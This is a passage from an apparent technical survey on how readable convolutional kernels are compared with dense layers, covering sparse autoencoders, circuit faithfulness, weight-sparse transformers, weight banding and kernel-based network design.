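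where b is a constant, each d<sub>i</sub> is a feature's direction, and f<sub>i</sub>(x) is how active that feature is. Training adds a penalty that keeps most of the f<sub>i</sub> at zero for any given input. In the cat and car example, a successful autoencoder would find the directions (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1).

Gorton trained autoencoders for InceptionV1 with two to eight times as many features as neurons, each on about five billion activations. She studied the missing curve detectors and also a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split this neuron mainly into three features: one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both.

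She suspected that the third feature, the double curve, was a failure of the method, so she trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. The double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew. This supports her suspicion, but it also shows that the features depend on a setting the researcher chooses, since the network's weights did not change.

Once features are combinations of neurons, the kernel between two of them is no longer stored anywhere in the network. If d<sub>c</sub> is the strength of an earlier feature in input channel c, and e<sub>o</sub> that of a later feature in output channel o, Olah and colleagues' formula for the weight between two directions becomes, for a convolution,

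$$F_{a,b}=\sum_{o}\sum_{c} e_o\,K_{o,c,a,b}\,d_c .$$

The result is still a grid that is small and easy to draw, with one number for each offset (a, b). But with 100 input and 100 output channels, each number is a sum over up to 10,000 of the original weights. The sum also leaves out the ReLU that the network applies to each output channel, so it can go wrong in the same ways as expanded weights. Changing the penalty changes the directions, and therefore the kernels, found for the same network.

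From mixed3a onwards, each InceptionV1 layer runs several convolutions of different sizes side by side, called branches, and stacks their outputs. Gorton at first trained on one branch at a time, expecting each feature to stay in the branch with the most suitable kernel size. When she trained on all of mixed3b, many features were spread across branches. Even the feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. The connection into such a feature mixes kernels of several sizes, so a picture of one branch's kernels would show only part of it.

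Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, applied the approach to the middle layers, mixed4a to mixed4e. His autoencoders had 16 features per neuron, so there are 256 times as many possible connections between features in two layers as between neurons. He describes two ways to find the important connections. One puts features in place of neurons in the weight formula. The other removes an earlier feature's activation, looks for the largest change in the next layer and finds the feature that best matches that change. This second method measures an effect on activations and does not use the weights.

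Bozoukov's example circuit runs through three layers. Features for left-facing and right-facing animals feed a more general animal feature, which feeds features for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs. It resembles the dog-head circuit, where separate pathways for the two directions also meet. But labels remain a weak point. Bozoukov says in one passage that the middle feature detects animals' faces and in another that it detects animals near the bottom of the picture. He also notes that visualizations in these layers are often too abstract to interpret without photographs.

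### Whether the same circuit appears twice

Programs can now choose a circuit's neurons, which removes some of the human judgement from case studies. Typically, the researcher collects images that share a concept, such as crocodiles, and the program ranks the channels by how much they contribute to the network's output. It keeps the highest-ranked channels and sets the others to zero. Some programs also use the kernels. *EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) ranks the connections in a ResNet-18 by multiplying the sum of each kernel's absolute weights by the activity of its input channel.

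Replacing a few images with others of the same kind can change the circuit these methods find. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, developed a way to limit this and tested it on the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, as well as on transformers. They ran the selection 1,000 times, leaving out each image with a probability of 60% in every run. A channel entered the circuit only if the runs chose it reliably, meaning more than 95% of the time.

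They then proved that small changes to the image set can't alter these decisions. If p is the probability of leaving out an image and τ is the required share of runs, the guarantee covers up to

$$r=\left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor=\left\lfloor \frac{\log 0.55}{\log 0.6}\right\rfloor=\lfloor 1.17\rfloor=1$$

change. Adding, removing or replacing one image leaves every certified channel in the circuit, with 99.9% confidence. Larger guarantees need more images.

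The researchers found circuits for 100 ImageNet classes. For each circuit, they set all other channels to zero and measured how often it recognised images of its class. The table shows the best results for ResNet-101, with the share of channels kept in brackets. ImageNet-C contains images degraded by effects such as blur or noise, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that such networks tend to get wrong.

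| Test images | Whole network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% (70%) | 92% (42%) |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |

The certified circuits were smaller and more accurate than the ordinary ones. For the class "digital watch", the channels with unstable results often responded to hands and wrists, which appear in many photographs of watches but aren't part of the watch. When the researchers repeated the search on other image collections, the certified circuits generally overlapped more with the originals than the ordinary ones did.

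However, the accuracy figures don't show that these circuits reproduce what the network does. Each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so one that always output "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. Removing channels that favour other classes raises the score for the same reason. On ImageNet-A, the whole network was right 7% of the time and its circuits 94%, so the circuits don't repeat most of the network's mistakes, whereas more faithful circuits would.

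The guarantee also covers only which channels belong to the circuit, not their labels or the role of the weights between them. In a layer with 1,024 channels, a circuit with about a third of them would have some 340, far more than the groups of neurons in the case studies contain.

Hamblin and colleagues pruned individual kernels. Their test is stricter in one respect, because it compares a neuron's responses before and after pruning. By that test, small circuits were faithful for some neurons but not others.

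Most of the recent tests of faithfulness in image models use transformers rather than convolutional networks. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) measures how much of a vision transformer's performance a circuit recovers and whether editing the circuit can make the model resist misleading text in images. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of sparse features and found that the feature circuits better reproduced the model's output. They also did better on a separate measure of causality, which the researchers added because a circuit can match the final output without matching the computation inside the network.

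## Experiments that compare convolutional and dense weights

To compare convolutional and dense layers directly, researchers could train a network of each kind on the same task, have the same people study both with the same methods, and count the hidden weights they could explain. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, so the evidence has to come from studies with other aims.

Some papers claim on little evidence that convolutional networks are easier to interpret than dense ones. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025) calls convolutional networks at least somewhat interpretable and says that dense ones do not appear to be. For convolution it cites the Circuits project, where the labels took months of work, but for dense layers it shows only a picture of raw weights. The researchers also trained a single dense layer to recognise handwritten digits from 784 pixels,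 once with the usual training objective and once with a new one. Accuracy was almost the same (92.50% and 92.49%), but with the new objective the weights for each output looked like the digit it stood for, and most weights at the edge of the image were almost zero. This weakens the contrast, because a dense layer that works directly on pixels can be readable or not depending on how it was trained.

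In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) came closer to having a single reader examine both kinds of layer. He gave Claude Opus 5.5, a large language model, every weight of some small image classifiers as plain text, with no tools, and asked what the networks had learned. In one design, the two hidden convolutional layers have about 23,000 weights and the dense hidden layer after them has 102,400.

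The model handled the first and last layers well. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, it found that the last layer separates the four vehicle outputs from the other six. When Ahmed renumbered the outputs, the model found the group at its new positions but named the classes in CIFAR-10's usual order, and it got all nine of the class pairs it interpreted wrong. It described only scattered samples from the middle layers, both convolutional and dense. This is weak evidence, since Ahmed tested no purely dense network and a reader without a calculator may be unable to follow 125,000 weights of any kind. But it doesn't suggest that unlabelled hidden kernels are easy to use.

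### Dense networks that learn local weights

A dense layer can represent any convolution, so training could in principle make a dense layer convolutional. If this happened regularly, the orderly appearance of kernels would come more from the training images than from the choice of a convolutional architecture.

*Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (Neyshabur, 2020) compares three networks that differ only in their first layer. The first has an ordinary convolution with 9×9 kernels, the second has the same local connections but separate weights at every position, and the third is fully dense. Neyshabur trained each for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10. He also trained the dense network with β-LASSO, which at each step pushes every weight slightly towards zero and then sets any weight with magnitude below βλ to exactly zero, where λ is the strength of the push. With λ = 0.00001 and β = 50,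 the threshold is 0.0005.

| First layer | Training | Weights into each output | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Ordinary | 243, shared by all positions | 87.05% |
| Local, not shared | Ordinary | 243 | 85.86% |
| Dense | Ordinary | 3,072 | 78.63% |
| Dense | β-LASSO | Fewer than 243 on average remain | 85.19% |

After ordinary training, the dense network's first-layer weights covered the whole image, although neighbouring weights tended to have similar values. With β-LASSO, each output kept weights only for scattered pixels in one small region, and these weights did not look like a smooth edge detector. Neyshabur attributes the scattering to adjacent pixels carrying nearly the same information.

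β-LASSO does not use information about which pixels are neighbours. Scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way would leave its accuracy unchanged, so the local arrangement of the weights must come from the images. Neyshabur did not try to make the network learn weight sharing, which also mattered less than locality in his comparison. Removing sharing lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, and removing locality lowered it by a further 7.2.

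Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, obtained local weights without any penalty, but on artificial images. They trained a dense network with 100 hidden neurons to tell apart two kinds of random 28×28 pattern, one of which varied more rapidly across the image than the other. The network got more than 98% right. To measure how concentrated a neuron's D incoming weights were, they computed

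$$\mathrm{IPR}(w) = \frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\left(\sum_i w_i^2\right)^2}.$$

The concentration of a neuron's weights is measured by a number that equals 1/784, or about 0.001, if all 784 weights are equal, and 1/9 if nine are equal and the rest are zero. During training, the weights of about half of the neurons became concentrated in a small region of the image. The weights of the others developed stripes or waves that covered the whole image.

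In a one-dimensional version of the task, the local neurons' regions together covered the whole input, and the weights had about the same shape in each region, as in a convolution. A convolutional network trained on this task learned kernels of the same shape, whether they were 9 or 59 positions wide. The dense network had in effect learned to apply one filter everywhere, though it took ten million examples of only 100 numbers each.

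The neurons became local only when the images had sharp edges. Ingrosso and Goldt made a control set with the same correlations between pairs of pixels as the original images but no sharp edges, so the images looked blurred. The network did almost as well on this set, but none of its neurons became local. On the original images, the weights began to concentrate only partway through training, at about the time the network's errors on the two sets began to differ.

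Real photographs have sharp edges too, but Ingrosso and Goldt note that dense networks trained to classify them do not develop convolutional structure by themselves. Neyshabur's network, for example, did not develop it under ordinary training. Both studies looked at weights that connect directly to pixels, the case where even a dense layer can be drawn as a picture.

### Image networks with dense layers over positions

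Two network designs from 2021 make it possible to examine deeper layers. Both cut a photograph into 14×14 patches and turn each patch into a list of channels. They then alternate dense layers that mix positions with dense layers that mix channels. The channel-mixing layers are the same as pointwise convolutions, so only the spatial mixing differs from a network like ConvNeXt.

*ResMLP* (Touvron, Bojanowski and Caron, 2021) used a single 196×196 matrix, shared by all channels, to mix positions. Each row contains the weights from all 196 patches to one output position and can be drawn as a 14×14 picture. In the early layers of a 24-layer network, these pictures showed small local patterns and looked like shifted copies of each other, although the design required neither property.

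The resemblance to convolution weakened with depth. In many layers, the weights also extended along the output patch's row and column in a cross, and a few long-range connections appeared as early as the second layer. In the last seven layers, each picture had one large weight for the patch itself and faint weights spread over the others. Those layers mostly return a patch's own value plus a broad average, which is somewhat similar to what the single-dot kernels that make up most of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny do.

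Touvron and colleagues then trained 12-layer versions with other ways of mixing positions:

| Position mixing | Weights in the network | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 196×196 | 15.4 million | 76.6% |
| 3×3 depthwise convolution | 14.9 million | 76.3% |
| 3×3 ordinary convolution | 30.8 million | 77.3% |
| None | 14.9 million | 56.5% |

Being able to connect distant patches therefore helped very little, at least in a network of this size. A dense position-mixing layer has 38,416 weights, compared with 3,456 for a depthwise layer with 384 channels.

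The other design, *MLP-Mixer* (2021), is less like a convolution. It mixes positions with two dense layers and a non-linear step between them. The paper shows the incoming weights of the hidden units, again as 14×14 pictures, for a network trained on a very large private collection of photographs. In the first mixing layer, some units responded to small regions and others to the whole image, and many came in pairs with opposite signs. Deeper layers had "no clearly identifiable structure". Heavy data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, also changed the patterns strongly.

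*Are we ready for a new paradigm shift?* (2021), a survey of such networks, concludes that their dense layers implement a scheme like convolution. This fits the early layers of ResMLP much better than it fits MLP-Mixer. The surveys of depthwise kernels found dots, edges and crosses at every depth in several networks, so fixing the kernel's size and sharing its weights seems to keep spatial patterns recognisable where a dense layer loses them.

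The choice of position-mixing layer may affect how the first layer's weights look. ConvMixer and MLP-Mixer both start by applying one set of weights to each patch. *Patches Are All You Need?* (2022), which introduced ConvMixer, found that its first-layer weights seemed more structured than MLP-Mixer's and looked much the same for 7×7 and 14×14 pixel patches. MLP-Mixer's weights showed smooth stripes for 32×32 patches but mostly fine patterns without clear structure for 16×16 patches. The paper cautions against reading much into this comparison, and some of ConvMixer's filters also looked like noise.

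Another experiment with MLP-Mixer shows how much the pictures depend on knowing where each weight belongs. The network trained exactly as well when the patches, and the pixels inside each patch, were shuffled in the same way for every image, while a 50-layer residual network did much worse. The shuffled Mixer's position-mixing weights would look like noise until someone undid the shuffling, but a layer between two lists of neurons has no original arrangement to restore.

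### Whether the zeros are what helps

Convolutional weights may also be readable because each output has few of them. In a layer with 100 channels on a 14×14 map, each output of a 3×3 convolution depends on 900 of the 19,600 inputs. The other 95% of the weights in the equivalent dense layer are zero.

Experiments on language models suggest that having many zero weights can make a network much easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do the task. At the same task loss, these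 circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits from dense models that predicted code equally well overall.

Some of the circuits were small enough to understand completely. The one for closing strings had nine connections. Another determined whether to close one list or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistakes, which suggests that they use a similar method.

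For a model of fixed size, having more zero weights made its predictions worse. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of comparable ability, and the researchers could not scale them past a few tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Even in the sparse models, some concepts remained spread over several neurons.

Convolution avoids this drawback because its zeros suit images and reduce computation, but they are also in different places from those in the sparse transformers. Each neuron in the sparse transformers can use only a few channels, so the network has little room to spread a concept over many. A convolution removes connections between distant positions but keeps every connection between channels, so its zeros give no reason to expect less superposition. Each output of a depthwise layer does use only one channel, and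 in the example only 9 of its 19,600 possible weights are nonzero, but the pointwise layer that follows connects all 100 channels again. By this reasoning, the convolutional counterpart of Gao's models would be a network with sparse pointwise layers.

The nearest thing to a measured comparison of readability also uses language models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* asks when a single weight matters. The researchers set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had another language model write a short rule for those places, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". They then tested the rule on new text. If the loss is L<sub>0</sub> for the intact model, L<sub>∅</sub> with the weight deleted everywhere, and L<sub>f</sub> with the weight restored only where the rule f holds, then

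$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}.$$

The "inverse" uses the same formula but restores the weight only where the rule does *not* hold. A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.10. If restoring it only where the rule holds brings the loss back to 2.01, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only where the rule does not hold gives 2.09, the inverse is 0.1. The researchers counted a weight as interpretable if the recovery was at least 0.75 and the inverse at most 0.25. They excluded rules that held for more than half of the text.

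| Model | Share of non-zero weights that passed reliably |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, same design and stories | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on general text (Pythia-70m) | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories are the fairest comparison because they differ mainly in sparsity. The percentages depend on which language model writes the rules, and they can shift by up to 30 points in a less strict version of the test, but the order of the models stayed the same. Even in the sparse models, most of the remaining weights failed the test. A rule that passes shows when a weight matters, but not what it contributes to the computation.

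Removing weights from a finished network may not have the same benefit. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) deleted 70% or 90% of a vision transformer's weights and then trained it further to recover its accuracy. The weights became more modular, meaning that the neurons split more cleanly into groups with strong connections inside each group. But the circuits for individual image classes did not shrink. In the original network, they contained 15.0% of the 74,160 nodes on average. In the pruned networks, they were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger when Zhang required them to reproduce their networks equally well.

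Those circuits contained three to nine times fewer weights only because pruning had removed weights everywhere. Some of the 16-fold difference that Gao and colleagues found may have the same cause, since they counted connections. But their smallest circuits also had very few nodes, and their models were sparse during training. A convolution has its zeros from the start of training, so in this respect it is closer to Gao's networks than to Zhang's.

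Zhang also cites earlier work in which pruning made dense networks, but not small convolutional ones, more modular than shuffled copies of their weights. This is one of the few results that compare the two kinds of network on the same measure, and it shows no advantage for convolution.

### Reading dense weights in other units

Dense weights may become readable after a change of units, even without zeros or a spatial layout. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) makes this change in language models using transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a dense block using a few active features at a time. Each feature reads from a direction e and writes to a direction d. The fixed part of the connection from feature i′ in one layer to feature i in a later one is the product d<sub>i′</sub> · e<sub>i</sub>. Multiplying this by the activity of feature i′ gives its direct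 contribution to feature i.

Their method, WeightLens, labels the features from the first layer upwards:

1. It compares the direction a feature reads from with every word fragment in the model's vocabulary, and keeps the fragments whose scores are extreme, at least 4 standard deviations from the average.
2. It finds the earlier features with unusually strong connections to this one and adds the words that describe them.
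3. It runs the model on each candidate word and keeps only those that activate the feature.

For features that respond to particular words regardless of context, descriptions based on the weights were as good as or better than those from methods that look at thousands of examples of a feature's activity. The weights were not enough to describe features that depend on context, so the researchers used a second method that needs activations.

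WeightLens depends on the vocabulary just as the interpretation of first-layer filters depends on pixels, because tokens and pixels are both inputs with known meanings. It also assumes that only extreme connections are meaningful. In the toy model of interference weights, useful and useless connections overlapped in size, so this rule would miss some of the useful ones. The weights it analyzes belong to the transcoder, which only approximates the original dense layers.

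Parameter decomposition works on the original weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced an early version, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) changed how the method decides which parts matter for a given input. The aim is to write a network's weights as a sum of simple components, of which each input needs only a few. A small example has two inputs and two outputs:

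$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

For the input (1, 1), the original matrix gives (4, 4). The first component alone gives the same output, and the second gives (0, 0). For the input (1, −1), only the second component contributes to the output. If the network receives only multiples of these two inputs, each component affects the output for only one of them, while every weight in the original matrix affects both.

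*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) lists four requirements for the components. They must add up to the original weights, removing any combination of inactive ones must not change the output, each must be as simple as possible, and each input should activate as few as possible. The most recent version of the method, described in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), has been scaled to a transformer with 28 million weights, not counting its word-embedding tables.

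These demonstrations use toy models and transformers, and nobody seems to have tried parameter decomposition on convolutional layers. Researchers have factorized those layers with NMF, which, unlike parameter decomposition, does not test whether the network can do without a component on a given input. If parameter decomposition works on large dense layers, being able to draw weights as a grid will matter less, because researchers could interpret each component from the inputs that need it.

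### What the comparisons support in each sense

The evidence suggests that convolutional weights are more likely than dense weights to form recognisable patterns. Dense layers have formed local patterns when trained with a sparsity penalty or on suitable artificial data, and also in the early layers of ResMLP and some early units of MLP-Mixer. The patterns in ResMLP and MLP-Mixer faded with depth, whereas several depthwise convolutional networks have clear shapes in all their layers. Pointwise convolutions don't share this advantage because their weights have no spatial pattern.

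Nobody has compared how easily people can work out the role of a connection in convolutional and dense layers. ResMLP would be a good place to start, because its dense and depthwise versions differ by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy and have the same kind of channel-mixing layers. If people worked out connections' roles more successfully in one version, the spatial layers would be the likely reason.

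In the strictest sense of interpretability, an account must predict the effect of changing a weight. The best measurement of this is the 9.6% against 1.5% for the two models trained on stories. It supports sparse weights over dense ones, but training determined which connections those models kept, including those between channels. Applying the same test to a convolutional network would require rules about image content instead of words.

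## What kernels have contributed to network design

Understanding a network's weights should help people design better networks. Some researchers have changed a network's design and shown how its trained weights change as a result. Others have examined trained networks, changed a design because of what they saw, and measured an improvement. Most of these improvements are small, and several came from examining something other than hidden kernels.

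### Stripes in the last convolutional layer

Many ImageNet classifiers have horizontal stripes in the weights of their last convolutional layer. The Circuits researchers noticed these stripes in three-colour pictures of each neuron's weights and at first thought they had found a bug. In *Weight Banding*, they looked for the cause by retraining a network with one change at a time.

A neuron with striped weights has nearly the same weights from left to right but very different ones from top to bottom. It therefore hardly distinguishes left from right, but responds to whether one feature lies above another. Stripes appear in InceptionV1, ResNet-50 and VGG19, but not in AlexNet.

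InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 end with global average pooling, which averages each channel over all positions before a dense layer classifies the image. The average records how much of a feature is present but not where it is. The researchers hypothesize that the stripes preserve some information about vertical position that pooling would otherwise destroy.

For example, suppose a column has three positions, channel A detects sky and channel B detects grass. From top to bottom, a normal photograph gives A = (1, 0, 0) and B = (0, 0, 1), while an upside-down one gives A = (0, 0, 1) and B = (1, 0, 0). Both channels average 1/3 in both photographs, so the dense layer can't distinguish the photographs. Suppose another neuron adds the value of A one position up to the value of B one position down, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. Its output is (0, 1, 0) for the normal photograph and (0, 0, 0) for the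 upside-down one. These average 1/3 and 0, so the dense layer can now distinguish the photographs. If this neuron had a wider kernel that ignored horizontal position, its weights would form a horizontal stripe at the top for A and another at the bottom for B.

To test the hypothesis, the researchers built a simple network with six groups of convolutions, pooling steps between the groups, and global average pooling at the end. After training on ImageNet, it always had stripes in its last convolutional layer and usually in the two layers before that.

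| Change to the simple network | Weights of the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|
| None | Horizontal stripes |
| All images turned by 90° | Vertical stripes |
| Global average pooling removed | No stripes |
| Averaging along each row only, which keeps vertical position | No stripes, but clear stripes in the layer before |

The run with rotated images is the most convincing evidence, because only the images changed and the stripes rotated with them. The stripes therefore reflect how photographs are oriented. Photographs have a consistent top and bottom, but a dog in one may face left or right.

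The other two results are harder to interpret. Removing the pooling also increased the dense layer from about 0.5 million weights to 25 million, because it now had separate weights for each of the 49 positions in the final map, and the network overfitted. Averaging along rows should have made the stripes unnecessary, since it gave the dense layer direct access to vertical position, but the stripes appeared one layer earlier. This result surprised the researchers, who did not explain it.

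They then repeated the rotation and the removal of pooling on three standard networks, training each from scratch. Rotating the images also rotated the stripes in all three. Removing the pooling step before the dense layers eliminated the stripes in InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, but not in VGG19.

VGG19 doesn't fit the hypothesis well, because it has stripes but doesn't use global average pooling. Its last pooling step only shrinks the map from 14×14 to 7×7, and the dense layer after it has separate weights for all 49 positions. AlexNet's dense layer also takes input from every position, yet AlexNet has no stripes. Global average pooling therefore seems to cause stripes in some networks, but they can form without it.

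The researchers could not say whether stripes are good or bad for a network. If the network could carry information about position more efficiently, its channels might be free to represent other things. They did not recommend any design changes.

### Neurons that gather in branches

In a layer split into parallel branches, neurons with similar functions tend to end up in the same branch. This is called branch specialization.

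AlexNet was split between two graphics cards because it did not fit in the memory of one. In every training run, the first-layer filters on one card became mostly colourless edge detectors, and those on the other became mostly colour detectors. Similarly, all ten curve detectors in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer are in its 5×5 branch, which contains only a fifth of the layer's neurons.

Neurons don't always sort this neatly, and many of the features Gorton found in mixed3b were spread over several branches. Branch specialization also gives designers little guidance. It suggests that splitting a layer will produce groups of related neurons, but it doesn't show whether the split will improve accuracy.

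### Coarse sampling and opposite pairs

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus reported the best-known design change to come from looking inside a network. They examined AlexNet's first-layer filters directly. For later layers, they traced strong responses back to the pixels that caused them.

Zeiler and Fergus found two faults in AlexNet. Its first layer had many very coarse and very fine patterns but few in between, and its second layer showed aliasing, false patterns that arise when a layer samples an image too sparsely. AlexNet's first layer uses 11×11 kernels and moves them four pixels at a time, so Zeiler and Fergus switched to 7×7 kernels and a step of two pixels. On ImageNet, the share of images whose correct category was not among the network's five best guesses fell from 18.1% in their copy of AlexNet to 16.5%.

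This substantial gain followed directly from what they saw. However, they looked at weights only in the first layer, which is easy to read, and in the second layer they looked at responses instead of kernels. The smaller step also makes the first layer compute about four times as many positions, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016) noticed that many filters in AlexNet's early layers come in pairs with nearly opposite weights. In *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, they attributed this to the ReLU. If a filter for edges that are brighter on the right is applied to an edge that is brighter on the left, its output might be −3, which the ReLU turns into 0. To keep that information, the network has to learn a second filter with the signs reversed.

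Their solution, the concatenated ReLU, passes on both the positive and the negative part of each output:

$$\mathrm{CReLU}(x) = \big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\big).$$

Concatenated ReLU (CReLU) outputs the positive and negative parts of each filter's response as separate channels, so a response of −3 becomes (0, 3). A layer therefore needs only half as many filters to produce the same number of channels. Shang and colleagues reported better accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with fewer weights.

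Opposite pairs became rarer in deeper layers, so the method is most useful early in a network. It also helps little in networks such as ConvNeXt, which have no ReLU between the depthwise and pointwise layers, because the pointwise layer can reverse a channel's sign by itself.

### Small networks based on pictures of kernels

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient CNN Architecture Design Guided by Visualization*, relied more heavily on hidden kernels. They drew kernels and feature maps from networks such as MobileNet and EfficientNet, which are designed to run on phones and other small devices. They then turned three observations into design rules:

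1. In layers that reduce the resolution of the map, many depthwise kernels look like a Gaussian blur. Designers could therefore use fixed blur kernels there.
2. In the middle of the network, many depthwise kernels have one large value at the centre and almost nothing around it, so they pass their input on nearly unchanged. Designers could replace some of them with a plain copy.
3. Many other kernels, mostly in earlier layers, resemble standard edge detectors. Designers might be able to replace learned kernels with fixed ones.

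The VGNetG networks apply the rules about blurring and copying. The table compares them with other small networks on ImageNet, giving running times for a batch of 16 images.

| Network | Weights | Accuracy | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGNetG, smallest | 1.00 million | 66.6% | 4.37 ms |
| MobileNetV2, half width | 1.97 million | 63.9% | 4.77 ms |
| VGNetG, medium | 1.50 million | 69.3% | 4.50 ms |
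| ShuffleNetV2 | 2.28 million | 69.4% | 6.15 ms |
| MobileNetV2, three-quarter width | 2.64 million | 69.8% | 5.15 ms |
| VGNetG, larger | 2.01 million | 71.3% | 4.45 ms |
| MobileNetV2, full width | 3.51 million | 72.0% | 5.87 ms |

The smallest VGNetG has half as many weights as its rival and is more accurate. The medium and larger versions are slightly less accurate than their rivals but have 34–43% fewer weights and run faster. Adding an attention step after the pointwise layers made these versions more accurate than their rivals but doubled their running time.

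It is less clear how much of this comes from the pictures of kernels. Zhang and colleagues tested fixed kernels in the medium network, with shorter training:

| Depthwise kernels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All learned | 67.6% |
| Fixed blurs where resolution drops, the rest learned | 68.0% |
| All fixed: six edge detectors and two blurs | 66.2% |
| Fixed blurs where resolution drops, four fixed edge detectors elsewhere | 64.4% |

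Pictures of the kernels showed that trained networks learn to do something similar to blurring an image before reducing its resolution. Signal-processing theory already recommended this step, and earlier researchers had added such blurs to networks. Fixed blurs raised accuracy by only 0.4 points.

Fixed edge detectors lowered accuracy, though by less than one might expect for a network that learned no spatial kernels at all.

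The copying rule can't directly account for most of the saved weights. In a layer with 224 channels, the 3×3 depthwise kernels have 2,016 weights, so replacing half of them with copies saves 1,008. A pointwise layer with 224 channels in and out has 50,176 weights, so the VGNetG block saves far more by halving its pointwise convolutions. The researchers did this for a different reason, having seen that feature maps in neighbouring layers were often near duplicates. Here, as with Zeiler and Fergus, pictures of activations seem to have mattered at least as much as pictures of weights.

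### Better starting values for large kernels

Training usually starts from independent random weights. Trockman and colleagues asked whether large depthwise kernels would train better if they started with the covariances of trained kernels.

Initializing a network's kernels from covariances measured in a trained network helped, especially with large kernels. Unexpectedly, smaller networks were better sources of covariances than networks of the same size. The best source for a network with 256 channels had 32 channels, and the best source for one with 32 layers had 8 layers.

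Training one network just to start another is inconvenient, so they also tried the formula that they used for frozen random kernels. They had designed it to imitate patterns in pictures of the covariances, and its width s grows with depth as

$$s(d) = s_0 + v\,d + \tfrac12 a\,d^2 ,$$

where d runs from 0 in the first layer to 1 in the last. With the better of their two settings for ConvNeXt Tiny (s<sub>0</sub> = 0.15, v = 0.25, a = 1), s is 0.15 in the first layer, 0.40 halfway through and 0.90 in the last.

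On CIFAR-10, starting from the formula raised the accuracy of a ConvMixer with 8 layers by up to 1.1 points and that of one with 24 layers by up to 1.6. A 16-layer version reached 90% accuracy in about half as many rounds of training. For large kernels, the formula even worked better than starting with the trained kernels themselves. Gains on ImageNet depended on the depth of the network and the length of training:

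| Network | Rounds of training | Ordinary start | Start from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvMixer, 512 channels, 12 layers | 50 | 67.03% | 67.41% |
| ConvMixer, 512 channels, 24 layers | 50 | 67.76% | 69.60% |
| ConvMixer, 512 channels, 32 layers | 50 | 65.00% | 68.84% |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 50 | 75.99% | 77.11% |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 150 | 79.74% | 79.81% |
| ConvMixer, 1,536 channels, 24 layers | 150 | 80.11% | 80.28% |

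The largest gain was in a 32-layer ConvMixer that trained badly with ordinary initialization, doing worse than the 24-layer version. With three times as much training, ConvNeXt Tiny's gain shrank from 1.12 points to 0.07. The remaining 0.07 points may be chance, since three runs of the similar ConvNeXt V2 Tiny had a standard deviation of 0.09 points in experiments by Lindeberg and colleagues. The formula therefore seems to speed up training more than it improves the finished network.

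Freezing the kernels saves further time because the computer doesn't have to calculate updates for them. Trockman and colleagues measured a speed-up of around 20% for 9×9 kernels and 40% for 15×15 kernels.

In *Neural Echos*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) chose the starting shapes more directly, using the difference of Gaussians. This function resembles both many trained depthwise kernels and the behaviour of nerve cells in the retina. Some of these cells respond to light in a small spot and are inhibited by light around it, while others do the reverse.

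The researchers therefore gave half of the starting kernels positive centres and the other half negative ones. For a kernel k pixels wide, they set the width of the surround to

$$\sigma \approx \frac{k}{4}\sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma^2}{-\ln\gamma}} ,$$

where γ is the ratio of the centre's width to the surround's. This makes the kernel change sign at a distance of about γk/2 from its middle. For a 7×7 kernel with γ = 0.25, this distance is 0.875 pixels, so the centre is a single pixel. They drew γ at random between 0 and 0.5 for each kernel, because the centres in trained kernels are usually small.

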